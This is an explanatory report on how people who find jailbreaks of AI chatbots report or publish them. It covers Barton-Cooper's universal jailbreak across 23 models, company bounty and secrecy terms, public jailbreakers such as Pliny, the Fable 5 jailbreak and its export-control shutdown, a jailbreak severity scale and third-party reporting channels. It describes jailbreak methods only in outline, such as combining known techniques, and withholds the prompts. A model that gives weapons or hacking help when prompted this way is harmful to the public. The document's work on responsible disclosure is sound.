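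Barton-Cooper and his co-author Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, tried Google's reporting buttons. A user can mark a reply as unsafe, but Google does not acknowledge the report or let the user track it. On a second form, for unlawful content, Google asks the user to explain which law the reply breaks and warns that it may take no action. Neither form has a place to describe a method that works on many different requests.

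The feedback button is a reasonable way to report a single bad reply to Google. The man who asked ChatGPT about a television show would have lost little by using a similar button, since the conversation itself was the evidence. The button is a poor way to report a universal jailbreak, because staff who see one reply may correct the model's behaviour on that subject without realising that the same method works on hundreds of others.

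By mid-2026 the main developers' public arrangements were as follows.

| Developer | What it offered someone with a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rewards for universal jailbreaks concerning biology, by application |
| OpenAI | Rewards in occasional private programmes, by application |
| Google | No rewards; feedback buttons in its products |
| xAI | No rewards; an email address |
| Meta | Rewards only for privacy and security flaws |
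| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral | No public bounty that the institute could find |

OpenAI opened a public bounty specifically for safety problems in March 2026, six months after Barton-Cooper's discovery. The bounty covers problems such as AI agents taking harmful actions, but OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks and invited researchers to apply to its private programmes when these open. OpenAI may still reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if the reporter can identify a discrete fix, which an amateur who has found a dangerous reply will rarely be able to do.

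Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* fits Barton-Cooper's discovery better than the other programmes do, because it covers universal jailbreaks and runs all year. Participants are asked to get answers to a set of harmful biological questions, which the company shares after accepting their applications. This is a sensible way to compare professional testers' results, but it is less suitable for someone who has already found something by accident. That person would have to apply, sign a secrecy agreement and do more testing before the report counted. In 2026 Anthropic also opened a channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks that doesn't require a secrecy agreement.

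Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they often needed personal contacts to get a finding to the right team, so an amateur with no contacts may never reach that team. Gleave has many contacts because FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, but he found that companies still disputed how serious his findings were and set their own timetables for fixing them.

Other researchers had similar trouble. A team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel warned leading companies about a jailbreak and found the response "underwhelming". One major company did not reply, and others dismissed the problem as not critical. In November 2025 the Italian safety group DexAI contacted every company whose models it had tested. According to eWeek, only Anthropic replied, saying it was reviewing the findings. These accounts come from people who felt ignored, and companies may have made changes without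 telling them. But both teams had institutional backing and still got little more acknowledgement than Kuszmar had.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google has explained its reasoning in the most detail. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

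The first reason makes sense for flaws that expose customers' data, but not for flaws that let a chatbot help with weapons, because the likely victims of a weapon are not using the chatbot. The second is a good reason to be careful about payment, but Google could accept reports without paying for them. Someone who has stumbled on a danger may care more about getting a reply than about money.

The third reason is stronger, since nobody can promise a complete repair. When Google launched its new programme, it told SecurityWeek that a reward programme was not "the right format" for content problems (*Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Google also argued such problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines. They reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they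 are right, a report of one jailbreak can be valuable even if countless others exist. And if a proper repair takes years, the company has more reason to find out early which requests its model will answer.

Reports that did fall within Google's scope were about as useful as those on its other products. Brown and Jaycox write that Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and that about one in six led to a change, a rate similar to that of its wider programme. They also write that staff who cannot reproduce a reported failure do not know whether the report is wrong, whether they themselves have made a mistake, or whether the failure happens only once in a hundred attempts.

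OpenAI deals with this partly by setting a threshold of 50% for how often an attack must work when hidden text takes control of a user's AI agent. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is far too strict because a rare failure can still do great damage. The same objection would apply to a similar threshold for dangerous advice. If a prompt works one time in ten, somebody who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^20). The staff member who checks the report may stop after three refusals, when a person who wants the answer would keep trying.

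Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked so reliably that reproducing it was not a problem. Reproducing a failure is more likely to be difficult when an amateur has had a single alarming conversation and, sensibly, has not tried to repeat it. A complete saved conversation gives staff the best chance of doing so.

A less flattering explanation for silence is that companies worry about lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Acknowledging a report creates such a record. This incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was fear of lawsuits or an overworked safety team. Ignoring reports is also legally risky, because the sender keeps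 a copy.

### Who fixed the problem

Some developers had fixed the problem by the time Barton-Cooper published his results in 2026, while others had released new models on which the jailbreak still worked. Anthropic's recent models resisted it completely, although an older one had failed every time. Meta's newest model blocked nearly every attempt. Google's newest model resisted much better than those from 2025 but still failed sometimes, and DeepSeek's latest model had hardly improved.

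He was surprised that newer versions of Grok refused almost everything, because Grok had been among the easiest models to defeat in autumn 2025. He also saw signs that xAI had added a safeguard for biological questions. xAI may have used his report or strengthened its safeguards for other reasons, but it never told him which. Similarly, no company had told Mark Pesce why his prompt stopped working.

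Better results on one prompt show that companies can do something about the problem, though they do not rule out similar failures. The models that resisted best seemed to combine safety training with separate filters that check requests or replies. The large differences between companies are hard to explain if jailbreaks are impossible to prevent.

Barton-Cooper tried to reach all the affected developers and sent the prompt to those he could contact. He was still inviting others to get in touch when he published, so some may never have received it, and it would be unfair to accuse every company that failed to act of ignoring him. Developers have good reason to maintain a working address for these reports, since without one they may never be told about a flaw.

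### What he published and what he kept back

Barton-Cooper did not release the jailbreak. He published the success rates for each model, a general description of the known techniques the prompt combined, and excerpts from dangerous replies with the quantities and procedures removed. He left out how he had used the techniques and which mattered most, and marked each omission. Affected companies and government AI safety institutes could request the full version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

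He gave several reasons for thinking this was safe. Other people had already published every technique, and he was withholding the prompt itself, which he considered the main hazard. He had also started trying to warn the companies almost a year earlier. He thought the results would help developers improve their defences, and that the public should know such methods still worked.

He worried that the summary might be enough for somebody to rebuild the jailbreak, and he recognised that ranking the models might direct attackers to the weakest. FAR.AI had recently published its own findings in similar detail, which gave him a precedent. But precedent is a weak guide in a new field, where the first few people to publish set the standard.

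He also thought that an independent researcher should not have to make this decision alone. He and Gleave want a third party to receive reports and coordinate publication for all developers. Without one, Barton-Cooper did part of that job himself, including deciding who could see the restricted version. The toxin researchers had IBBIS and a committee to review such requests. Amateurs would find it hard to review requests themselves, because few could check who was asking. Sending the details only to the company's published official address is safer than answering requests for them.

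Naming the models was the most debatable choice. Barton-Cooper showed malicious readers which models were weakest, whereas GAO did not match chatbots to attack plans. His ranking also lets customers and legislators see which developers have neglected their safeguards, and it puts pressure on companies that did not respond to private reports. GAO could get companies' attention without this pressure, but Barton-Cooper often could not. The case for naming a company is therefore stronger when it has had a fair chance to act than when nobody managed to reach it.

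### Known techniques in a new combination

The claim that every technique was already public is only partly reassuring, because the new finding was the combination. Developers had presumably trained their models to resist many of these techniques, yet the models failed when Barton-Cooper combined them. A list of the techniques therefore reveals some of what was new.

Suppose an attacker knows 20 published techniques and the successful jailbreak uses three of them. There are 1,140 ways to choose three from 20. If a summary lists the right three, the attacker only has to work out how to fit them together. A skilled attacker with a program that tests prompts automatically might try all 1,140 anyway. Someone without those skills would probably give up, so the summary helps that person much more. Lewis and colleagues raised the same concern about mousepox.

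Barton-Cooper's tests support this concern. He removed one part of the prompt at a time and measured how well the rest worked. Removing one part made the jailbreak fail almost completely on several models, while removing another made no difference on any of them. Knowing which parts matter would save an attacker a lot of effort. He withheld that information, which was probably a more important precaution than removing a few details from the replies.

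The better argument for his summary is that other people were finding similar jailbreaks without it. One well-known jailbreaker independently published a prompt much like his. FAR.AI combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If so many combinations work, concealing one of them does little to protect the public. Some models also answered some of the dangerous questions when he asked them directly, so hiding a jailbreak would not have kept those answers from anyone.

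This argument depends on how easy it is to find another combination, which varies from model to model. It is convincing for a model with hundreds of known jailbreaks, but much less so for a well-defended model on which only one works. The parts would already be public in both cases, so that fact alone can't determine whether a summary is safe.

The DexAI researchers also withheld their prompts, according to Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*. But they told reporters the general idea and supplied a simplified example, and TechPlugged quotes their warning that making similar prompts is "probably easier than one might think". Withholding the exact wording works only when the wording is hard to produce. If the researchers are right, the main hazard was the idea, which the headlines had already spread.

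Barton-Cooper could have made his main recommendation, that developers test their models against combinations of known techniques, without listing the techniques he had used. Companies that wanted the list could have asked him for it. Outside researchers would have lost some detail, but the public would have lost very little. An amateur should usually publish only that the safeguards failed, how badly, and what the companies did about it, which is all most people need to know.

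Waiting longer would not have solved the problem, because some of the vulnerable models were downloadable and nobody can recall them. Nearly a year of private reporting was a reasonable time to wait before publishing the general results, but because those models can't be recalled, there is good reason never to publish the prompt.

### Checking a tool before release

If Barton-Cooper had released his code as planned, he would have unknowingly published most of a universal jailbreak. He avoided this by spending an afternoon examining how much somebody would have to change to make the code harmful, a question researchers can easily forget to ask about their own tools. He found that the changes would take a few hours' work.

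Researchers who study dangerous behaviour often need tools that make a model behave badly under controlled conditions, but someone who downloads such a tool can remove the controls. Like the nerve-agent scientists, the researchers may be so used to the tool's intended purpose that they find its harmful use hard to see. A colleague outside the project may notice it sooner.

Keeping the tools secret along with the prompt would have protected the public from the jailbreak, but it would also have held back some useful safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute has since used tools similar to Barton-Cooper's to test models before their release, so other researchers evidently had a legitimate use for them. He could share his tools with people he trusted and leave the risky prompt out of any public version.

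Hobbyists also share prompts, scripts and altered models, usually without review. The warning sign is that a tool gets a model to do something it would normally refuse, even if the purpose is good, such as writing a crime novel or testing a filter. Someone who notices this can hold the tool back and describe it privately to the model's developer, without first finishing the jailbreak to find out how dangerous it is.

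Barton-Cooper sent his 179 test questions to each of the 23 models, which let him compare developers, and he was trained to handle the thousands of potentially dangerous replies. But he needed only a few screenshots for his message to xAI. An amateur who repeated the full experiment would have to protect a collection of dangerous material and would be unlikely to get a better response from the developer.

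## Public posting, bounties and secrecy terms

Rich Barton-Cooper reported his jailbreak to xAI privately instead of publishing it, and received only an automated reply. People who post a working jailbreak on social media usually get more of a response, often on the same day. Some AI companies pay for jailbreaks to encourage private reporting, but they usually require the finder to keep them secret, sometimes permanently.

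### Why people post at once

In early 2023 Alex Albert ran a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors shared prompts and voted on how well each one worked. Fortune (2023) reported that a newsletter he had started in February had several thousand followers by April. The top-rated prompts on the website were also the most useful to somebody with bad intentions.

The best-known public jailbreaker is an anonymous, self-taught person who goes by Pliny the Liberator and often posts about a new model within hours of its release. According to *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, a profile on a personal blog, Pliny had no background in software engineering but has received a place on *TIME*'s 2025 list of influential people in AI, an unrestricted grant from the investor Marc Andreessen, and short contracts to test models. People with no employer to vouch for them can get work by breaking models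 publicly, but they gain no reputation from a private report that nobody acknowledges.

Pliny's stated reasons are mostly matters of principle. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of a podcast interview, mentions freedom of information and transparency, which Pliny thinks matter more as AI models become extensions of billions of people's minds. The podcast's own notes, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, add the view that safeguards are "security theater". On this view, locking down one company's model is futile when freely available models are close behind, and real safety work happens in the physical world. Pliny also dislikes being told what they can't do, according to Global Village Space's *Inside the world of LLM jailbreaking*.

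Pliny also publishes what appear to be system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. The argument from transparency supports these posts better than it supports the jailbreaks. Users have a fair interest in reading system prompts, and Anthropic publishes its own. A working jailbreak tells ordinary users little about how a model influences them, and it gives other readers a tool for misusing the model.

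Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked nearly every time on some companies' models but never on Anthropic's recent ones. Some safeguards evidently have some effect, so the claim that they are only for show is overstated. Pliny's argument is stronger for freely available models, because no company can protect the public from an answer that a downloaded model will also give.

Some researchers publish flaws in retaliation or to force a quick repair, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They mention one who recently publicly disclosed six flaws in Microsoft products, and they blame such episodes partly on companies that make legal threats or break promises to people who report in good faith.

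Publicity can speed up a repair, and may have done so when Sammy Azdoufal demonstrated the robot vacuum flaw to The Verge. But DJI could close that flaw on its own servers. With a posted jailbreak, the developer can block the exact wording, but readers can still adapt it or try it on other companies' models. The post may force one company to act while leaving others more exposed.

### The biology bounties

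In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online and challenged the public to find a single jailbreak that would get through eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that a bug in the interface let some participants, including Pliny, advance without jailbreaking the model.

HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, an average of nearly 900 each. Four teams shared $55,000, which would be about $160 per person if split among all participants. Most earned nothing, so the followers gained by posting publicly are a more dependable reward than a bounty.

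Pliny did not take part in the $30,000 bounty. Latent Space lists complaints about the bug, faulty judging and changing criteria for success, and a demand that the contest's data be open to everyone. Pliny's group of 28 jailbreakers, BT6, turns down work if it cannot publish the data. Open data would have helped outside researchers build defences, but it would also have included successful jailbreaks and the model's answers about chemical weapons. Anthropic might have met part of the demand by releasing only failed attempts.

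That spring, Anthropic made its next bounty invitation-only, explaining in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that this would let it give participants timely feedback. The concern is reasonable, given how many worthless reports curl received when anyone could claim a reward.

Anthropic and OpenAI now run ongoing bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward in July. The table compares OpenAI's July terms with Anthropic's May terms.

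| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | People whose application it accepts; the form asks for name, affiliation and experience | People whose application it accepts |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Partial success | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | A sliding scale, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are |
| Secrecy | A non-disclosure agreement | A non-disclosure agreement that covers even flaws Anthropic has fixed |
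| Who judges the result | OpenAI | Anthropic, by an internal rubric |

These bounties suit people who look for jailbreaks deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the version that opened in April, required one prompt that would get answers to all five test questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, so a single alarming reply would not qualify. It promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed.

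Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that someone who is turned down by the companies or won't accept the secrecy terms has no safe official way to report a biological jailbreak directly. People with the least experience to list on the form are the most likely to be in that position.

### Secrecy before and after a fix

The case for secrecy before a fix is strong. If the finder of a universal jailbreak posts it while it still works, anyone can use it to collect dangerous answers, which the company cannot take back. A secrecy agreement also discourages the finder from posting early and lets the company share its test questions and details of its defences.

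Some secrecy is also sensible afterwards, because the full prompt may still work on other companies' models or on downloaded copies.

The agreements cover much more than the prompt. OpenAI's April terms applied to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's terms let participants reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need consent to disclose any jailbreak, and this requirement never expires. Anthropic may store, share and publish what they submit indefinitely. It can therefore announce that its safeguards survived testing, and participants who got past them cannot publicly describe how without its consent.

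Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such secrecy terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, they point out, a researcher kept quiet for a few months and could still talk privately to others affected by the flaw. Companies also have an interest in grading a jailbreak as minor, and a participant who disagrees cannot show the evidence to anyone else. The agreements could easily allow participants to show it to an independent biologist, which would address the objection a company could raise that few outsiders are qualified to judge biological instructions.

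The effect on other developers is harder to defend. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find an ordinary security flaw to report it separately to every AI company affected. But someone who submits a biological jailbreak that also works on other companies' chatbots apparently needs Anthropic's permission to warn those companies.

Companies can warn one another instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share this kind of information. But it does not publish how much they share, so the finder cannot tell whether the warning reached anyone.

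Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower secrecy agreements. Companies would keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected developers. These terms would preserve nearly all the protection that secrecy gives the public. Anyone considering a bounty should ask for these exceptions in writing before signing.

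### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a private report had far larger consequences than any public jailbreak. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations and released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

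Pliny soon announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its first claim is plausible because the service automatically passed sensitive requests to an older model.

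The consequential report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next, based on accounts from two people familiar with Amazon. The company promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

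Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that Amazon shared its report with officials that night, and that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called the administration. It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon's report led to the government's action, but Amazon will not discuss its conversations with officials, so the details of how the report reached them come from anonymous accounts.

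The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had warned Anthropic and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

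At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model (CNAS 2026).

That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a narrow potential jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of the month, also disclosed that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then, Anthropic had tested several less capable models, including some from other companies, and all of them could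 produce the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the model had done ordinary defensive work, and that no company could prevent this without making its model worse at repairing software. She was apparently the only outside expert to have read the report, which makes her account valuable but also means nobody independent could check it.

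One official told Axios that they did not consider other companies' models a national security threat, because none had reached Mythos's level. On that view, even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could be the first sign of a larger one that would expose the strongest hacking model in the world. This was a good reason to investigate urgently but a weaker one to withdraw the model within hours, since the report had not shown that anyone could reach the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

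Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming requests more often, much as Moussouris had predicted. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

Amazon had done what disclosure norms usually recommend by telling the developer promptly and keeping the technique private. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. David Kuszmar had reported a chatbot failure to the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency in 2024, and neither helped him. Officials had become much more worried about AI by 2026, but their response probably also depended a lot on who made the report. Someone who reports to a government should say plainly how serious the finding appears to be and what nobody has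 yet checked, because officials may act before anyone else can tell them.

### A channel without secrecy terms

When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit one through HackerOne without signing a secrecy agreement. They may publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. It has promised that a team will watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

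These terms suit an amateur far better than the biology bounty's, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want Anthropic to extend them to biological and chemical weapons. They think the government's action pressured the company into being more open about cybersecurity. Another reason may be that computer security already has customs for publishing flaws, while biologists are warier of doing so. But a biological jailbreak is at least as important to report, and Anthropic could accept reports from anyone without letting them publish the dangerous answers.

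Anthropic had also concluded that companies and officials needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that computer security has long had one for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic drafted a similar system for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

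The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

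If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, a fix would take a long time.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same result today scores zero for capability gain because every scanner already detects the flaw. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would apparently score zero too, since much weaker models could do the same work.

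This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it can fail when a jailbreak works on many companies' models. If each company counted its rivals' jailbroken models as tools already available, all of them could score the added danger as zero and none would have to act. The fair comparison is with what people can get without a jailbreak.

Scoring discoverability can encourage people to post their findings publicly. A public technique gets the full score, while one that "a trusted reporter" keeps confidential can score zero. If two people find the same jailbreak, and one reports it privately while the other posts it, the posted version is more urgent and may deserve the higher level. But if the company answers the highest levels first, the person who reported privately will wait longer for a reply. Companies can avoid encouraging public posting by acknowledging every report within a fixed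 time, whatever its level. They will also have to decide whether a stranger with no record counts as trusted.

The scale covers only cybersecurity, so a company cannot use it to grade a chatbot's advice about poisons. Even for cybersecurity, the developer may still assign the scores itself. But a finder who knows the four questions can answer them in the first message and challenge a low grade on a particular point.

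### Warning or self-promotion

A finder's actions are a better guide than their motives to whether publication is responsible. Connor Leahy built his copy of GPT-2 partly for attention but then held it back, and a person with no interest in fame can still post something dangerous.

A public post can be judged first by whether it gives more detail than a warning needs, as a working prompt or full screenshots of a dangerous answer would. GAO warned the public about four chatbots without printing any of the plans they had produced, and Barton-Cooper published success rates for 23 models but withheld his jailbreak.

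The dates are also informative. A person who posts on the day a model is released has given its developer no time to act. If they describe where they reported the problem, when, and what reply they got, they have at least tried, and readers can direct some of their criticism at a company that did not answer.

A serious warning also includes facts that weaken it. Barton-Cooper reported that a biologist had found some of the replies incomplete or wrong, which made his results less dramatic and easier to believe. Someone who claims that a model is completely broken may be right, but readers have little reason to assume so if that person hasn't compared its answers with what is already public or asked an expert to look at them.

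Companies also promote themselves, so the same questions apply to them. Anthropic's first statement about Fable 5 left out the exploit code that the company disclosed 18 days later. If a company advertises how well its safeguards withstood testing but its bounty terms bar participants from describing their successes, it is also asking readers to take its word for the results.

It is reasonable for finders to want credit, and giving it can reward them for not publishing the details. CERT/CC thanked Kuszmar by name after he reported privately. In its account of the 2025 contest, HackerOne credited one team with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one, without revealing either. Anthropic could give self-taught participants in its biology bounty something to show an employer by letting participants announce a confirmed finding, with its date and severity, once the company has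 fixed the problem.

A finder can also protect a claim to credit without the company's help by posting a cryptographic hash of the full report before submitting it. A hash is a short code that a standard program computes from the text, and nobody can work out a long report from it. If someone else later claims the discovery, the finder can show the report privately to a person both sides trust, who can check that it produces the same code.

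## Channels for outsiders' reports and the legal risks of using them

People who keep a dangerous finding private still need somewhere to report it. Many AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes or demand broad secrecy, so researchers have designed channels for a third party to run, one of which is available as a demo. California has a working portal that anyone can use, though most accidental discoveries fall outside its scope. Neither the demo nor the portal protects the sender from a lawsuit or an account ban.

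### Four designs

The earliest of the four designs treats dangerous capabilities as a matter of national security. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among finders, a coordinator and defenders. Finders include AI companies, the evaluators they hire, government testers and independent researchers. They report to the coordinator, preferably a US government body, which passes the important reports to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm. Depending on the danger, that could be the model's developer, a company that makes DNA to order, or an agency that protects the power grid.

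Reporting to a coordinator suits a new capability better than reporting to a single developer. The Raleigh scientists who found that their software could design nerve agents had no company to ask for a fix, but a coordinator might have known whom to warn.

O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before the public learns of a dangerous capability. They explain that this works only if malicious people do not yet know about the capability or cannot get access to it. In one of their hypothetical examples, a developer notices a model's hacking ability during training, and government agencies use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities before a hostile country has anything similar. Accidental discoverers, however, usually find a capability in a product that is already on sale and open to anyone, so defenders have only until somebody else notices it.

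In 2025 a group of 34 authors proposed a system that would give more help to people outside the companies. Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. An outsider would fill in a standard report with the system's name, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone affected, including companies that build apps on the model. The center would also set the delay before publication for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it.

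The plan recommends that reports on a model's answers state how often the bad answer appears. This would help companies reproduce the flaw, but someone who finds the flaw by accident could measure its frequency only by repeatedly asking for dangerous material, so an amateur can reasonably leave it out.

FLARE-AI implements part of that plan in software. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms required from four fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to about 20, for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. When researchers who had found flaws in several companies' models asked the team where to report them, the team often named several places, each with its own form. FLARE-AI replaces these with one form that has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The sender chooses who gets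 the report, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that a central clearinghouse accept reports all year, have specialists grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish with credit and pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people find in each model and how long the fixes take.

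| Design | Who may report | Who receives the report | What it asks for | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities (2024) | Developers, hired evaluators, government testers, independent researchers | A coordinator, then defenders | Evidence of a dangerous capability | The coordinator limits who knows, to give defenders time |
| Disclosure Coordination Center (2025) | Users and outside researchers | The center, then everyone affected | A standard report, ideally with figures on how often the flaw appears | The center sets the delay for sensitive flaws |
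| FLARE-AI (2026) | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Whomever the sender selects | Six required fields, up to 30 in all | The sender |
| Clearinghouse (2026) | Users and researchers who pass an identity check and accept secrecy terms | The clearinghouse, then affected developers and government bodies | A jailbreak that specialists can grade | The clearinghouse, after a limited embargo |

The clearinghouse would be the hardest for an amateur to use. Its identity check and secrecy agreement suit professionals who will keep handling dangerous material, but someone who only wants to hand over one conversation hardly needs either. Anonymous reporting is easier for a frightened person, but the DIYbio question service showed that advisers cannot ask follow-up questions if they cannot reach the sender. Longpre and Appel propose solving this with a reporting interface that lets an anonymous sender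 keep talking to the company while it fixes the problem.

A central body would have a large advantage over a form that keeps no records, because it could estimate how many people hold a finding. The unilateralist's curse depends on this number, and an amateur cannot know it. If five strangers report the same jailbreak in a week, the coordinator knows that the jailbreak will not stay secret for long, and can shorten the embargo or press the developer to hurry. FLARE-AI leaves the decision about publication to the sender, who has the least information about who else knows.

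### One find's route through FLARE-AI

If FLARE-AI had existed in 2025, the man who asked ChatGPT about a television show could have used it to report the reply about self-harm. He would first have answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw had already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involved child sexual abuse material. As far as he knew, the answer to all three was no, so the form would presumably have classified the flaw as a hazard, meaning something that could lead to harm. Someone who had received instructions for a weapon would answer yes to the second question and get further questions about misuse.

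He would then identify the product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model and version, and whether the person used a website, an app or another company's product. Ordinary users often don't know the version, and security researchers who tried early prototypes asked for an "unknown" option.

Next he would describe what happened and choose the kind of harm from a list. The form separates severity for one person from severity for society, because a problem that seems minor in one conversation can be serious when millions of people use the product. It also shows company policies the reply may have violated.

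The optional fields are for steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting files and a session identifier, which lets the company find the conversation in its own logs. For a dangerous find, the session identifier is probably the best evidence to include, because the company can read the whole exchange without the sender copying it into a report that may go to several organisations.

The form also asks about plans to publish. Organisations that receive reports said they need this information to decide which reports are urgent, but only two of the 12 systems in the survey, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked for it. The man would use this question to mention any journalist he had told.

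At the eighth and last step, he would download the report and see a suggested list of recipients, which could include OpenAI, coordinators and public databases of AI incidents. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would send the databases only the public information. Even so, someone with dangerous material should remove the databases from the list, because they are meant to make their contents available.

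*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the version released in July 2026 as a demo that delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. The man would have to send the file himself to anyone else on the list. He would have a well-organised report and a page listing 15 places to send one, but no assurance that anyone would answer.

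It is unclear how well FLARE-AI works for amateurs. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and only security researchers tested the prototypes by filing reports. Some of the academics could not tell whether the form was for everyday users or experts, and the team then designed it for both. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up triage. They could start with a trial among people who have never reported a flaw.

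### What governments offer

Members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" involving the largest AI models to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, required the office to set up this channel for both developers and the public. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal and invites confidential reports from the public.

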